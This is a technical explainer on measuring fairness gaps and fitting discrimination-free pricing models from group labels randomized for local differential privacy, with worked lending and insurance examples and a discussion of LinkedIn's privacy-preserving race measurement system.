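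If an attacker initially thinks groups A and B are equally likely for an applicant, a report improves the attacker's guess at any ε above zero. It is therefore safer to set a limit on the odds factor e^ε, which is the same whatever the attacker believed beforehand.

Applicants probably cannot choose ε themselves. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), a study of how people decide whether to share health data with an app, considered it unlikely that users could assess how different values would affect them. It also suggested that some people equate the added noise with "lying", which may discourage them from using a method that protects them.

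People respond to ε when someone explains it. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) found that people who received information about ε were more willing to share data than people who read a state-of-the-art explanation of differential privacy without it. Their willingness fell as the protection weakened. A lender that discloses a high ε should therefore expect fewer answers, which offsets some of the accuracy gained from adding less noise.

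An explanation also has to state what ε covers. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what a privacy label should contain, experts agreed most on the "unit of privacy", meaning what the guarantee protects. For group labels, the lender should say whether ε covers one report or everything a person reports over time.

### A procedure

*Differential Privacy* (2015), a paper on choosing ε with estimation theory, starts from the accuracy the analyst wants, given as a confidence interval and a confidence level. Hsu and colleagues balance the analyst's interest in accuracy against the interests of people deciding whether to take part. A lender can combine the two approaches with the steps below, which are for two groups. In these steps, v is the variance of the outcome, which for approvals is the approval rate times one minus the approval rate.

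1. Fix the smallest gap g that the lender must be able to detect and the share p of the smaller group.
2. Calculate how many true labels would be enough: m = 7.84 · v / (g² · p(1 − p)).
3. Divide m by the number of people who will report, and call the result f. If f is above 1, no value of ε is enough.
4. Calculate t = √(f / (f + 4p(1 − p)(1 − f))). The ε needed is ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)).
5. Translate e^ε into odds for an applicant and decide whether that is acceptable. If it is not, collect more reports, settle for detecting a larger gap, or drop the plan.

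The 7.84 comes from a common standard for statistical tests, under which the test detects a real gap of size g 80% of the time and reports a gap where none exists 5% of the time. Step 4 works because label noise reduces the effective sample size by about the same factor when estimating a small gap as when estimating a group's share.

Suppose the lender wants to detect a gap of 5 points in approval rates. The overall approval rate is 54%, so v is 0.248, and with 30% of applicants in B the lender would need about 3,700 true labels. It has 10,000 applicants, so f is 0.37 and ε has to be about 1.5. A report can then multiply the odds by up to 4.6. If an applicant reports B, the chance that they belong to B rises from 30% to 66%.

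If the lender considers that ε too high and wants to stay at ε = 1, it needs 20,000 applicants to meet the 5-point target. If it has only 10,000 and stays at ln 3, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is about 6.5 points. That is enough to find the example's 20-point gap, but the lender would miss many smaller ones. If B were one of six groups that applicants choose from, the 5-point target would take an ε of about 2.2, and a report could multiply the odds that an applicant belongs to a given group by nine.

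Gaps are harder to detect when one group is small. If B made up only 5% of the 10,000 applicants, detecting a 5-point gap would require 16,400 true labels, so the lender could not detect it reliably even if everyone told the truth. Detecting a 10-point gap would require an ε of 2.8. At ε = 1, it would require about 84,000 applicants.

The numbers also depend on which definition of fairness the lender uses. To compare false-positive rates, it can use only applicants who would not repay. If A had 700 such applicants and B had 600, and the lender approved about half of them, the smallest detectable gap at ε = ln 3 would be around 16 points. Mozannar and colleagues prove an error bound for equalized-odds audits that grows as the smallest combination of group and outcome shrinks. A lender planning such an audit should therefore apply the procedure to that combination, which may be much smaller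 than the smallest group.

### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn's production system, which Osoba and colleagues described in 2026, uses randomized response on real race data, but in a supporting role. The company wants to know whether its ranking systems treat members of different races alike. For all but the 6% or so of American members who answered its voluntary survey, it uses a proxy method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and ZIP code with census tables:

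P(race | surname, ZIP code) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(ZIP code | race)

The result is a probability for each of six categories. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the system, gives mock figures in which someone named Diaz in a Californian ZIP code has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white. LinkedIn never picks one category for a member, so Diaz's outcome would count with a weight of 0.81 towards the Hispanic average and 0.13 towards the white one.

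LinkedIn randomizes the survey answers with the k-group rule, using six categories and ε = 4.5. The keep probability is 90/(90 + 5), so 5.26% of answers flip. LinkedIn then puts the randomized answers in one table with the proxy estimates. A survey answer would stand out as a 100% probability, so the company lowers every probability above 82.5% to just below that threshold and spreads the difference randomly over the other categories. A high probability might then come from a survey answer or from a surname strongly associated with one category.

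The measurement involves two teams. The Responsible AI team holds the race probabilities and the product team holds the results of the ranking system:

1. The Responsible AI team encrypts the member IDs and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes the readable table.
2. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back, along with its own encrypted IDs and results.
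3. The Responsible AI team adds its encryption to the product team's IDs. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a member now has the same scrambled ID in both tables. The team matches the rows and deletes the IDs.
4. It decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer belong to identifiable members, and uses them as weights to add up the results. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, keeps the results unreadable to it throughout.
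5. The product team decrypts the totals and divides to get each group's average.

An earlier LinkedIn design was closer to what a lender with randomized labels would have. According to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, the company considered randomizing the survey answers, storing them in encrypted form and decrypting them under strict access controls for each measurement. It dropped this design because staff would have worked with readable data about identifiable members, and because the stored table would have kept false labels attached to real members. Osoba and colleagues add that the potential for harm grows with the amount of sensitive data a company holds and how long it keeps it. LinkedIn's final system generates its race data for each measurement and deletes it afterwards.

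### Is 4.5 too high?

Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that a privacy parameter of 4.5 is "on the high end" of what researchers consider a strong guarantee by itself. At that value, a single answer can multiply an observer's odds that a member belongs to the reported group by 90, which would raise a 10% probability to 91%. Osoba and colleagues argue that randomization is one layer among several and that encryption provides most of the protection within a measurement. They use the noise for the narrower purpose of stopping anyone from identifying survey respondents by comparing repeated measurements.

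A high ε is poorly suited to protecting members across repeated runs. If the system draws new noise each time, someone who could see a member's answers from two runs could multiply the odds that the member belongs to a particular group by up to 8,100. The usual remedy is to reuse a stored answer, but LinkedIn has ruled out storing randomized answers, and Osoba and colleagues describe no other way to repeat a draw. Most of the protection across runs therefore seems to come from deleting IDs and from rules on who may run which measurements. These safeguards may well be sufficient, but they depend on LinkedIn keeping its promises, which ε does not measure.

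The high ε keeps the data accurate, which matters because the system does not appear to correct for the flips. Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed such a correction as future work in 2024. Osoba and colleagues describe no correction step and no longer list it among their plans. At ε = 1, about two in three survey answers would have been false, so using them without correction would have made little sense.

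Flipping 5.26% of answers does little damage for large groups, but the damage is considerable for a group that makes up 1% of respondents. About 0.95% of respondents would report that group truthfully and 1.04% would report it falsely, so more than half of its apparent members would belong to other groups. Survey answers are a small part of LinkedIn's data, which limits the effect of these errors on the final averages. Clipping reduces the influence of survey answers further, since even a true answer counts for at most 82.5% of a person.

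Osoba and colleagues report no statistically significant racial disparity in either of two ranking systems. For one system, they put Black, Hispanic and Native American members in one group and everyone else in another, because comparing six groups pair by pair would have required enough data for 15 pairings. Their measurement system flags a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly. With noisy, uncorrected labels, it is likely to miss a modest gap, so the results are better evidence against large disparities than against small ones.

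### Proxies and encryption without noise

A lender could also use proxies alone, which helps where the law forbids asking applicants for their group or few people respond. But Mozannar and colleagues point to research showing that proxies can underestimate discrimination. BISG assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race, but Asian Americans named Kim are more likely than others to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. BISG is also less accurate for younger people, and it relies on US census tables. When a surname and ZIP code give little information about race, the person counts almost equally towards every group, which pulls the measured gap between groups towards zero.

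Encrypted computation can use exact labels, so it need not weaken the signal. In a test on synthetic data, LinkedIn's encrypted pipeline reproduced the known answers to within 0.0003. But encrypted systems take more engineering, and Osoba and colleagues put the cost of testing at ten or more times that of a comparable system run by one party.

Encryption also hides only the inputs. If a lender measured the approval rate of group B for 1,000 applicants and then for 999 of them, the difference could reveal the label of the applicant left out. LinkedIn's rules therefore set a minimum population and restrict repeated measurements on nearly identical sets of members. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a model trained under encryption may similarly leak information about individuals. Noise in the labels limits both kinds of leak, so it complements encryption.

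Airbnb measures gaps in booking acceptance with an outside partner and releases data only in groups large enough to hide each person. Meta uses BISG to check how it delivers advertisements and adds noise to the totals. All of these systems start from labels or proxies that some organization already holds, so none of them hides a person's answer from the organization that collects it.

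## Measuring gaps between groups from reported labels

Once the lender has one report per applicant at ε = ln 3, it can match the reports to its decisions and count approvals by reported group. For the 10,000 applicants in the example, the expected counts are:

| | Approved | Rejected | All | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports A | 3,450 | 2,550 | 6,000 | 57.5% |
| Reports B | 1,950 | 2,050 | 4,000 | 48.75% |

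The naive gap, which treats reported labels as true, is 8.75 percentage points, while the true gap is 20. Of the 1,950 approved applicants who report B, only 900 belong to B. The other 1,050 belong to A but had their labels flipped, which raises the approval rate for reported B towards A's.

An error this large can change the result of an audit. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Group B's approval rate is 67% of group A's by true labels but 85% by reported labels, so the lender would wrongly pass.

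### The attenuation factor

The approval rate among people who report a given label is an average of the two groups' true rates, weighted by how many members of each group report it. Group B makes up 56.25% of the applicants who report B and 12.5% of those who report A, a difference of 43.75 points. The naive gap, which is the difference in approval rates between the two sets of reporters, is therefore 43.75% of the true gap.

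With p as B's true share and q as its reported share, the difference is

πp/q − (1 − π)p/(1 − q) = p(π − q) / (q(1 − q)) = (2π − 1) · p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

The last step follows from q = (1 − π) + (2π − 1)p, which gives π − q = (2π − 1)(1 − p). The result is the attenuation factor, the fraction of the true gap that remains when groups are defined by reported labels. Here it is 0.5 × 0.21/0.24 = 0.4375.

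The factor depends on the size of the groups as well as on ε. A true gap of 20 points would appear as:

| ε | B is 50% of applicants | B is 30% | B is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| ln 3 | 10.0 | 8.75 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 10.2 |

When B is small, most people who report B belong to A, so even an ε of 3 hides half the gap.

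Ghoukasian and Asoodeh derive the same ratio for rules that keep the two groups' labels with different probabilities. They then look for the rule that shrinks the gap most at a given ε, to prepare data for training a classifier. In the example, that rule would keep five in six of B's labels and half of A's, and the 20-point gap would appear as 5.8 points. Whatever its merits for training, the rule is bad for an audit because it makes the gap harder to detect while the lender's decisions remain just as unequal.

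### Undoing the response matrix

Because the flip rate is known, the lender can recover the true rates from the table of reports:

1. Estimate how many approved applicants belong to B. If nobody in B had been approved, a quarter of the 5,400 approved applicants would still have reported B, or 1,350. The actual count is 1,950, which is 600 more. Each approved member of B adds 0.5 to the expected count, because a member of B reports B 75% of the time and a member of A 25%. So there are 600/0.5 = 1,200 approved members of B, or 12% of all applicants.
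2. Estimate B's size in the same way, which gives 3,000 members, or 30% of applicants.
3. Divide. 12%/30% = 40%, which is B's true approval rate.

The same steps give 60% for A and a corrected gap of 20 points. Each step has to use counts because the response matrix describes how people spread across reports, not how rates mix. A lender that applied the correction directly to the rates of 57.5% and 48.75% would get 61.9% and 44.4%, a gap of 17.5 points.

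The correction can also be seen as a set of weights. Inverting the two-group response matrix at ε = ln 3 gives 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so each applicant who reports B counts as 1.5 members of B and −0.5 members of A. Each applicant's weights sum to 1, and the negative weights cancel the false reports on average.

Weighting by group probabilities works only if the probabilities account for whatever links the decision to the group. If the lender weighted its reports the way Osoba and colleagues weight proxy estimates, an applicant who reports B would count as 0.5625 of a member of B and 0.4375 of a member of A. The estimated gap would be 4.4 points, half the naive one, because the weights mix the groups a second time. Mozannar and colleagues prove that weighting gives consistent estimates for equalized odds if each weight is the probability of the group given the applicant's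 features and outcome.

### More groups and equalized odds

For k groups, let t_d be the share of all applicants who belong to group d and got approval, and u_s the share who report s and got approval. Then

u_s = Σ_d Q(s | d) · t_d, or in matrix form u = Qt, so that t = Q⁻¹u

where each row of the matrix Q is a reported label. The group shares follow from the shares of reports in the same way, and dividing one by the other gives the approval rates. Under the k-group rule, the matrix algebra reduces to one formula. Let w = (1 − π)/(k − 1) be the chance of reporting any particular wrong label, and let n(·) count applicants:

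corrected rate for d = [n(approved, reports d) − w · n(approved)] / [n(reports d) − w · n]

If the outcome is an amount, such as the size of a loan, the lender replaces the counts of approvals with sums.

Correction matters more with three or more groups, because noise can put their rates in the wrong order. Inverting the formula shows that each group's reported rate lies between its true rate and the overall approval rate, and that small groups move furthest. Suppose groups A, B and C make up 60%, 35% and 5% of applicants and have approval rates of 60%, 45% and 30%. At ε = ln 3, the reported rates are 56.9%, 49.9% and 51.1%, so group C appears to do better than B despite having the lowest true rate. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that the k-group rule never widens the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but the naive estimate can still identify the wrong group as having the lowest rate.

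For equalized odds, the lender applies the formula separately to applicants who repaid and applicants who did not. This is valid because a report depends only on the true label, and not on the outcome. Take again the 700 members of A and 600 members of B who would not repay, and suppose that the lender approved 420 and 240 of them, so that the false-positive rates are 60% and 40%. Of these 1,300 people, 625 are expected to report B, and 285 of those got approval. The naive rate is 45.6%, while the corrected rate is

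(285 − 0.25 × 660) / (625 − 0.25 × 1,300) = 120/300 = 40%

The naive gap in false-positive rates is 10.0 points. Among the 8,700 applicants who would repay, the approval rates are also 60% and 40%, but the naive gap is only 8.4 points because B is a smaller part of that pool. Someone using the uncorrected figures would wrongly conclude that the lender treats the groups more unequally when it makes mistakes.

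### When uncorrected reports are enough

If a decision rule does not use the reported label, the naive gap is exactly zero, apart from chance, if and only if the true gap is exactly zero. Mozannar and colleagues prove this for demographic parity, equalized odds, and definitions that compare accuracy or the share of wrong approvals or rejections.

The proof starts from the fact that each reported rate is a weighted average of the true rates:

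P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = Σ_d P(D = d | S = s) · P(Ŷ = 1 | D = d)

If every group has the same true rate c, every reported rate is also c, because each is a weighted average of the true rates. The converse holds if every group has members and people report their true label more often than any particular wrong one. The matrix of weights is then invertible, so only one set of true rates can produce a given set of reported rates. Since true rates of c produce reported rates of c, if every reported rate is c, every true rate must be c.

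Because of this equivalence, a lender can test whether there is any gap without correcting for the noise. In the example, the naive gap is 8.6 times its standard error and the corrected gap is 8.5 times its standard error, so the two tests are about equally likely to detect a gap. With true labels, the ratio would be 18.7. For comparisons among more than two groups, *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (Friedberg and Rogers, 2022) develops tests that use the known noise and can detect differences that standard tests miss. The method also covers experiments in which a company changes its product for some users and checks whether a gap widened.

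Friedberg and Rogers, who worked at LinkedIn, planned for analysts to reuse one stored table of randomized labels for hundreds of experiments a day. LinkedIn later decided not to keep that kind of table.

### Why approximate fairness does not carry over

No real decision rule gives exactly equal rates, so auditors allow a tolerance. A tolerance that suits the true gap is too loose for the naive gap. If the lender accepts any rule with a naive gap of up to 5 points, it will accept rules with true gaps of up to 5/0.4375 = 11.4 points. If B made up 5% of applicants, it would accept rules with true gaps of up to 42 points.

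To allow a true gap of up to 5 points, the lender should either correct the estimate or lower its limit on the naive gap to 2.2 points. For equalized odds, it needs a separate limit for each of the two rates because their attenuation factors differ. Mozannar and colleagues warn that training a model to be approximately fair on reported labels without such an adjustment "may create the illusion of non-discrimination".

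### When the decision uses the report

Suppose the lender tries to close the naive gap. It approves a random 350 of the 2,050 rejected applicants who report B. This raises the approval rate among people who report B to 57.5%, the same as among those who report A, so the naive gap is now zero.

The true gap is still 14 points, with approval rates now 47.7% in B and 61.7% in A. About 230 of the extra approvals go to members of B and 120 to members of A whose labels flipped. The matrix correction does not detect the gap either, because it would estimate 57.5% for both groups. It assumes that, among people with the same true label, the report is unrelated to the decision. That assumption fails here because an applicant in either group is more likely to be approved after reporting B.

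Reported labels can also suggest a gap where none exists. Mozannar and colleagues construct a rule that approves each applicant with probability 1/(2π) if the report is correct and never if it is wrong. At π = 0.75, this approves half of each group, so the true approval rates are equal. But the rates calculated from reported labels in the example would be 58.3% for A and 37.5% for B. No lender could apply this rule, because lenders don't know whose reports are correct.

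The lender can still audit decisions that use reports if it kept a record of its original decisions. It corrects the original approval rates, which gives 40% for B and 60% for the other group. It also knows that it later approved 17.1% of the rejected applicants who reported B. Members of B report B 75% of the time, so 12.8% of B's rejected applicants were later approved, and B's final rate is 40% + 60% × 12.8% = 47.7%. Mozannar and colleagues use the same decomposition.

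American credit law forbids lenders to use race or sex in a decision, but a model can still be influenced by reports in its training data without taking them as an input. A flexible model that memorizes individual cases could make decisions that depend on the reports of the people it was trained on. The lender should therefore audit its model on applicants who were not in the training data.

### A guarantee on the error

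Mozannar and colleagues also give a bound on how far the corrected estimate can be from the truth. Let P be the share of all applicants in the smallest combination of group and outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every estimated equalized-odds gap is at most

√(ln(16/δ) / (2n)) · 4C² / P², where C = (e^ε + k − 2) / (e^ε − 1)

provided that n is at least 8 ln(8k/δ)/P. The constant C measures the cost of privacy. It is the diagonal entry of the inverse response matrix, or the number of group members that one report of a group counts for. At ε = ln 3 it is 1.5 with two groups and 3.5 with six. At ε = 0.1 with two groups it is 10.5. Without noise it would be 1.

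The bound correctly implies that errors grow with more privacy, more groups and smaller subgroups, but it is far too cautious as a guide to sample size. The smallest subgroup in the example is the 6% of applicants who belong to B and would not repay. Under the bound, a 95% guarantee that the error is at most 10 percentage points requires 1.8 billion applicants. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the gap in false-positive rates would have a margin of 10 percentage points with about 12,000.

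Part of the difference is that the bound holds for any data and covers all the gaps at once. But the bound also overstates how fast the required sample size grows as privacy gets stronger. When ε is small, C is roughly (k − 1)/ε, and the sample size in the bound depends on C⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by 16. In practice, halving ε only quadruples the required sample size. The lender is better off using the bound to see which quantities matter and choosing its sample size with the procedure in the previous section.

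### Confidence intervals

For an interval, the lender needs the standard error of the corrected gap. It can calculate this by giving each applicant a score,

z = a(Ŷ − r_A)/p_A − b(Ŷ − r_B)/p_B

where a and b are the weights that the applicant's report contributes to A and B (1.5 or −0.5 in the example), r_A and r_B are the corrected approval rates, and p_A and p_B are the corrected group shares. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. For 10,000 applicants, the results are:

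| Labels | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | 1.1 | 17.9 to 22.1 |
| Reported, naive | 8.75 | 1.0 | 6.8 to 10.7 |
| Reported, corrected | 20 | 2.3 | 15.4 to 24.6 |

The naive interval is the narrowest and is far from the true gap. With a million applicants, it would run from about 8.6 to 8.9 points. Friedberg and Rogers show that naive intervals fail in the same way and derive intervals that account for the noise.

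The variances of the two groups' corrected rates can't simply be added to get the variance of the gap, because both rates are calculated from the same reports and their errors are linked. If chance leads the lender to credit too many approvals to B, it credits too few to A. With true labels, analysts can add the variances because the groups contain different people. Doing so here would give a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 2.3. The score formula accounts for the link, as does a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole applicants, with their reports and decisions, and recalculates the gap each time.

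### Rates below 0 or above 1

Corrected approval rates can fall below 0% or above 100%. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants belong to B and the lender approved 450 of those 500, a true rate of 90%. At ε = ln 3, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 10 points, so it exceeds 100% in roughly one sample in six. This happens because the subtraction removes the expected number of false reports, while the actual number in any one sample is a little higher or lower.

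If the lender only wants the gap, it should leave the estimated rate above 100% unchanged, since cutting it to 100% would make the gap too small on average. Mozannar and colleagues also note that differences need no adjustment. If the lender wants to publish the rate itself, it can cut it to 100% and report the interval alongside it.

When the rates themselves matter, Mozannar and colleagues propose moving the estimates to the nearest set of non-negative numbers that add up to one. This is the right adjustment for group shares, but approval rates don't have to add up to one, and the adjustment would turn rates of 80% and 70% into 55% and 45%. Limiting each rate to between 0 and 1 avoids this. The lender could also use maximum likelihood, choosing the possible rates that best explain the observed table.

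A more serious problem arises when the estimated size of the group is close to zero, because the correction divides by that size. If a group made up 1% of applicants, the lender would expect 2,550 reports of it, of which 2,475 would be false. In about one sample in eight, the total would fall below 2,500 by chance, making the corrected number of members negative and any rate calculated from it meaningless. The lender should then merge the group with another, collect more reports or say that it cannot measure the gap.

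An estimate that falls several standard errors outside the possible range suggests that the assumptions are wrong, perhaps because the devices used a different flip rate than assumed or because the decisions depended on the reports.

### Audits by an outside party

A regulator might check a lender's model by sending it made-up applicants. This can mislead, because the gap between groups depends on who actually applies. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained an income model on data from California, where its true gap between men and women was 1 point. When they estimated that gap using people from other states, they were off by about 13 points on average.

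They propose that the company add the model's decisions to its own records and release a private version to the auditor. The company could randomize every column separately, including the decision, and the auditor would correct for the known noise. In the lending example, randomizing both the decision and the label at ε = ln 3 would halve the naive gap again, to 4.4 points. The auditor would have to correct for both kinds of flip, and the total privacy loss would double. Alternatively, the company could release synthetic data generated from a statistical model that preserves the relationship between group, outcome and decision.

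In both versions the company already holds the true labels, so the noise protects people from the auditor but not from the company. Randomizing features that the fairness calculation does not use uses up privacy budget without improving the audit. A lender with locally randomized labels could give the auditor only the reported labels, decisions and outcomes.

### Hiding the outcome too

Friedberg and Rogers randomize only the group label, since the company already knows the outcome and the test is meant to check whether the outcome is related to the group. But if there is a gap, the outcome itself reveals something about a person's group. In the example, being rejected multiplies an applicant's odds of belonging to B by 1.5, before anyone sees the applicant's reported label. The lender cannot avoid knowing the outcome because it makes the decision.

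In other settings the outcome can stay private. Federated learning trains a shared model, such as a phone keyboard's word predictor, on many devices without collecting their data. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, study how a company could check whether such a model works worse for one group. Each phone measures the model's performance on its own data as a score from −1 to 1, then:

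1. It randomizes the group label.
2. If the label flipped, it replaces the score with 0.
3. It turns the score into +1 or −1 at random, with +1 more likely for higher scores.
4. It randomizes that sign with a second flip and sends the label and the sign.

Phones with flipped labels send +1 and −1 equally often, so their signs cancel out on average and do not shrink the gap between the groups' averages. The company adds up the signs for a reported group and divides by the group's true size and the known keep probabilities. Juarez and Korolova prove that the estimated gap is correct on average and show that the errors for the two groups are uncorrelated, unlike the errors in the lender's corrected rates.

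Juarez and Korolova, however, overstate the privacy guarantee when they conclude that the total privacy loss is the larger of the losses from the two flips. If both flips use ε = ln 3, a member of B with a perfect score sends "B, +1" with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, and a member of A does so with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The ratio is 4.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.5, but the stated guarantee allows a ratio of at most 3. The actual loss exceeds the stated one by no more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

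The method needs a very large number of devices. Juarez and Korolova calculate that measuring the gap to within one percentage point with 99% probability requires an ε of 1.86 with 10 million phones and 0.63 with 100 million. Allowing for the extra loss raises these figures to about 2.4 and 0.9. Their calculation uses a loose inequality, so fewer phones may be enough in practice. Keyboards and voice assistants have this many users, but most lenders do not. Even at that scale, small groups are difficult to measure because the error grows quickly for groups with less than 1% of users.

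## Fitting a regression or pricing model to reported labels

An audit compares one rate per group, but an insurer setting prices or a lender scoring applicants needs a prediction for every combination of features. They may also want features such as address or smoking to count only for their own contribution, not as stand-ins for race or sex.

### Three prices

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) defines three prices for a policy, where the outcome Y is the number or cost of claims.

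- The best-estimate price is μ(x, d), the average outcome for people with features x in group d. It is the most accurate price, but it openly charges people differently by group.
- The unawareness price is μ(x), the average that ignores the group.
- The discrimination-free price, h*(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P*(d), averages the group-specific prices using shares P*(d) that are the same for every customer.

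*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) treats each group's share of the whole portfolio as the most natural choice for P*.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented health insurance portfolio. Women account for 45% of its policies, 85% of its smokers and 30% of its non-smokers. The claims per policy are:

| | Women | Men | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
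|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Smoking raises claims by 13% among women and 5% among men, yet the unawareness price is 30% higher for smokers than for non-smokers. Most of that difference arises because smokers are usually women, who claim more. The discrimination-free price for a smoker is 0.45 × 0.241 + 0.55 × 0.167 = 0.200, 9% more than for a non-smoker.

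This price does not aim at demographic parity. The formula only stops smoking from acting as a proxy for sex, so women can still pay more on average if more of them smoke. The prices can also add up to more or less than total claims. In the example, they cover 110.8 claims when there were 112. Lindholm and colleagues close the gap by raising women's share in P* from 44.8% to 48.3%. An insurer could instead raise every price by 1.1%, since it knows its total claims without any labels.

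*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative that calculates the price under an adjusted probability distribution for each set of permitted features. In its worked example, where men are the riskier group, this price for the riskiest customers is higher than even the best-estimate price for men.

### Why each group needs its own prediction

An insurer can calculate the unawareness price from features and outcomes alone. The discrimination-free price for a male smoker also depends on what a female smoker would cost, so the insurer has to know μ(x, d) for every group at every x. It needs group labels to fit the model, but it can price a new customer from x alone.

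Treating reported labels as true defeats the purpose, because the resulting price is close to the unawareness price. If the insurer in the example had only labels randomized at ε = ln 3, the claim rates of smokers who report "woman" and "man" would be 0.236 and 0.215. Weighting these rates by the reported shares gives a price of 0.225, compared with an unawareness price of 0.229. Noisier labels bring the two rates closer together and the price closer to the unawareness price.

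Some prices cannot be estimated even with perfect labels. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a feature recording a degree from a girls' college. No man has this feature, so there is no data on what a man with it would cost. Randomized labels hide the problem, because at ε = ln 3 a quarter of the college's graduates report "man". An insurer should therefore check the number of people in each combination of group and feature, corrected for the randomization, before relying on the price for that combination.

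### Giving every record a weight in every fit

Zhang and colleagues solve the problem by fitting one model f_d for each group d and letting every record take part in every fit. Let W_d(s) be the weight that a record with reported label s has in the fit for group d. With k groups,

W_d(s) = (π + k − 2)/(kπ − 1) if s = d

W_d(s) = (π − 1)/(kπ − 1) if s ≠ d

These weights are the entries of the inverse response matrix, so with two groups and ε = ln 3 they are 1.5 and −0.5, the same values used to correct the approval rates. With three groups at the same ε, they are 2 and −0.5.

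The formulas follow from two requirements. Call the weights a when the report matches d and b when it does not. A member of group d should count once on average in d's fit, so

πa + (1 − π)b = 1

A member of any other group should count zero on average. Such a person reports d with probability w = (1 − π)/(k − 1), so

wa + (1 − w)b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (π − w)(a − b) = 1, so a − b = (k − 1)/(kπ − 1). The second equation gives b = −w(a − b) = (π − 1)/(kπ − 1). Adding a − b to this gives a.

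Let L be a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the outcome, such as squared error. Zhang and colleagues choose the models that minimize the corrected loss

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_d W_d(s_i) · L(f_d(x_i), y_i)

Since each f_d appears only in its own terms, the analyst can fit the groups one at a time.

We can check the corrected loss on the lender's approvals. Suppose the model for group B is a single number c, with squared error as the loss. The best c is the weighted average of the outcomes, (1.5 × 1,950 − 0.5 × 3,450)/(1.5 × 4,000 − 0.5 × 6,000) = 1,200/3,000 = 40%, which matches the matrix correction. The corrected loss extends the matrix correction to models with features.

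To get a discrimination-free price from reported labels, the insurer then does the following:

1. Calculate the weights from π and k.
2. Estimate each group's share as the average of W_d(s_i) over all records.
3. Fit f_d for each group by minimizing the corrected loss.
4. Charge a customer with features x the sum over groups of f_d(x) times the group's share.

Implementations of the paper's method should take the weights from its proofs, because the off-diagonal entries in its main lemma are wrong when there are more than two groups. The lemma states the loss with a second matrix, Π⁻¹, which converts averages among people who report each label into averages among true members. The paper's appendix derives the correct entries, Π⁻¹_dj = W_d(j) · P(S = j)/P(D = d). Each row of the matrix should add up to 1, but for groups of 60%, 35% and 5% at ε = ln 3, the lemma's formula gives a row for the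 smallest group that adds up to −2.8.

### Why the fit is consistent

The analyst wants to minimize R(f) = E[L(f_D(X), Y)], the expected loss when each person's outcome is compared with the prediction for their true group. The proof that minimizing the corrected loss achieves this has two parts.

One part shows that the corrected loss is right on average. Given the true label, the report does not depend on the features or the outcome, so

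E[W_d(S) | X, Y, D] = 1 if D = d, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying by the loss and summing over groups leaves only the term for the person's true group:

E[Σ_d W_d(S) · L(f_d(X), Y)] = E[L(f_D(X), Y)] = R(f)

The other part deals with the fact that the analyst picks the model after seeing the data. Let Δ be the largest difference between R̂(f) and R(f) over all the models under consideration, let f̂ be the model that minimizes the corrected loss, and let f* be the one that minimizes the true loss. Then

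R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + Δ ≤ R̂(f*) + Δ ≤ R(f*) + 2Δ

The middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest corrected loss. If Δ shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the true loss of f̂ approaches the best achievable. With squared error, the best f_d(x) is μ(x, d). The method therefore finds the group-specific prices if the model class contains them, and otherwise the closest approximation in the class.

The argument depends on four conditions:

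- The analyst knows π, and π is above 1/k. Estimating π from the data is possible but adds its own error.
- The noise is independent of X and Y given D. This fails if people in some neighbourhoods follow the rule less faithfully, or if someone used the reports to decide the outcomes.
- The loss has an upper limit. Squared error on claims has none unless claims are capped, so strictly the guarantee does not cover many ordinary pricing models.
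- The class of models is limited enough for Δ to shrink. A model that can memorize each record violates this.

Zhang and colleagues put a number on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) ≤ R(f*) + 4ℜ_n + 2Mc · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

M is the largest possible loss, and ℜ_n is the Rademacher complexity of the weighted losses, which measures how well the models can fit pure noise in n records. The constant c is the sum of the absolute values of a record's weights. For two groups, c equals 1/(2π − 1). At ε = ln 3, c equals the number of groups.

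Like the earlier bound for equalized odds, this one is very conservative. For the lender's approvals with squared error, M is 1, so with 10,000 applicants and δ = 5%, the last term alone is 0.049. Using group-specific rates instead of one rate for everybody lowers the average squared error by at most 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.0084, and the last term falls to that level only at about 340,000 applicants. The actual estimate is much more accurate than the bound suggests, since the standard error of B's corrected approval rate is 1.7 percentage points, against 0.9 with true labels.

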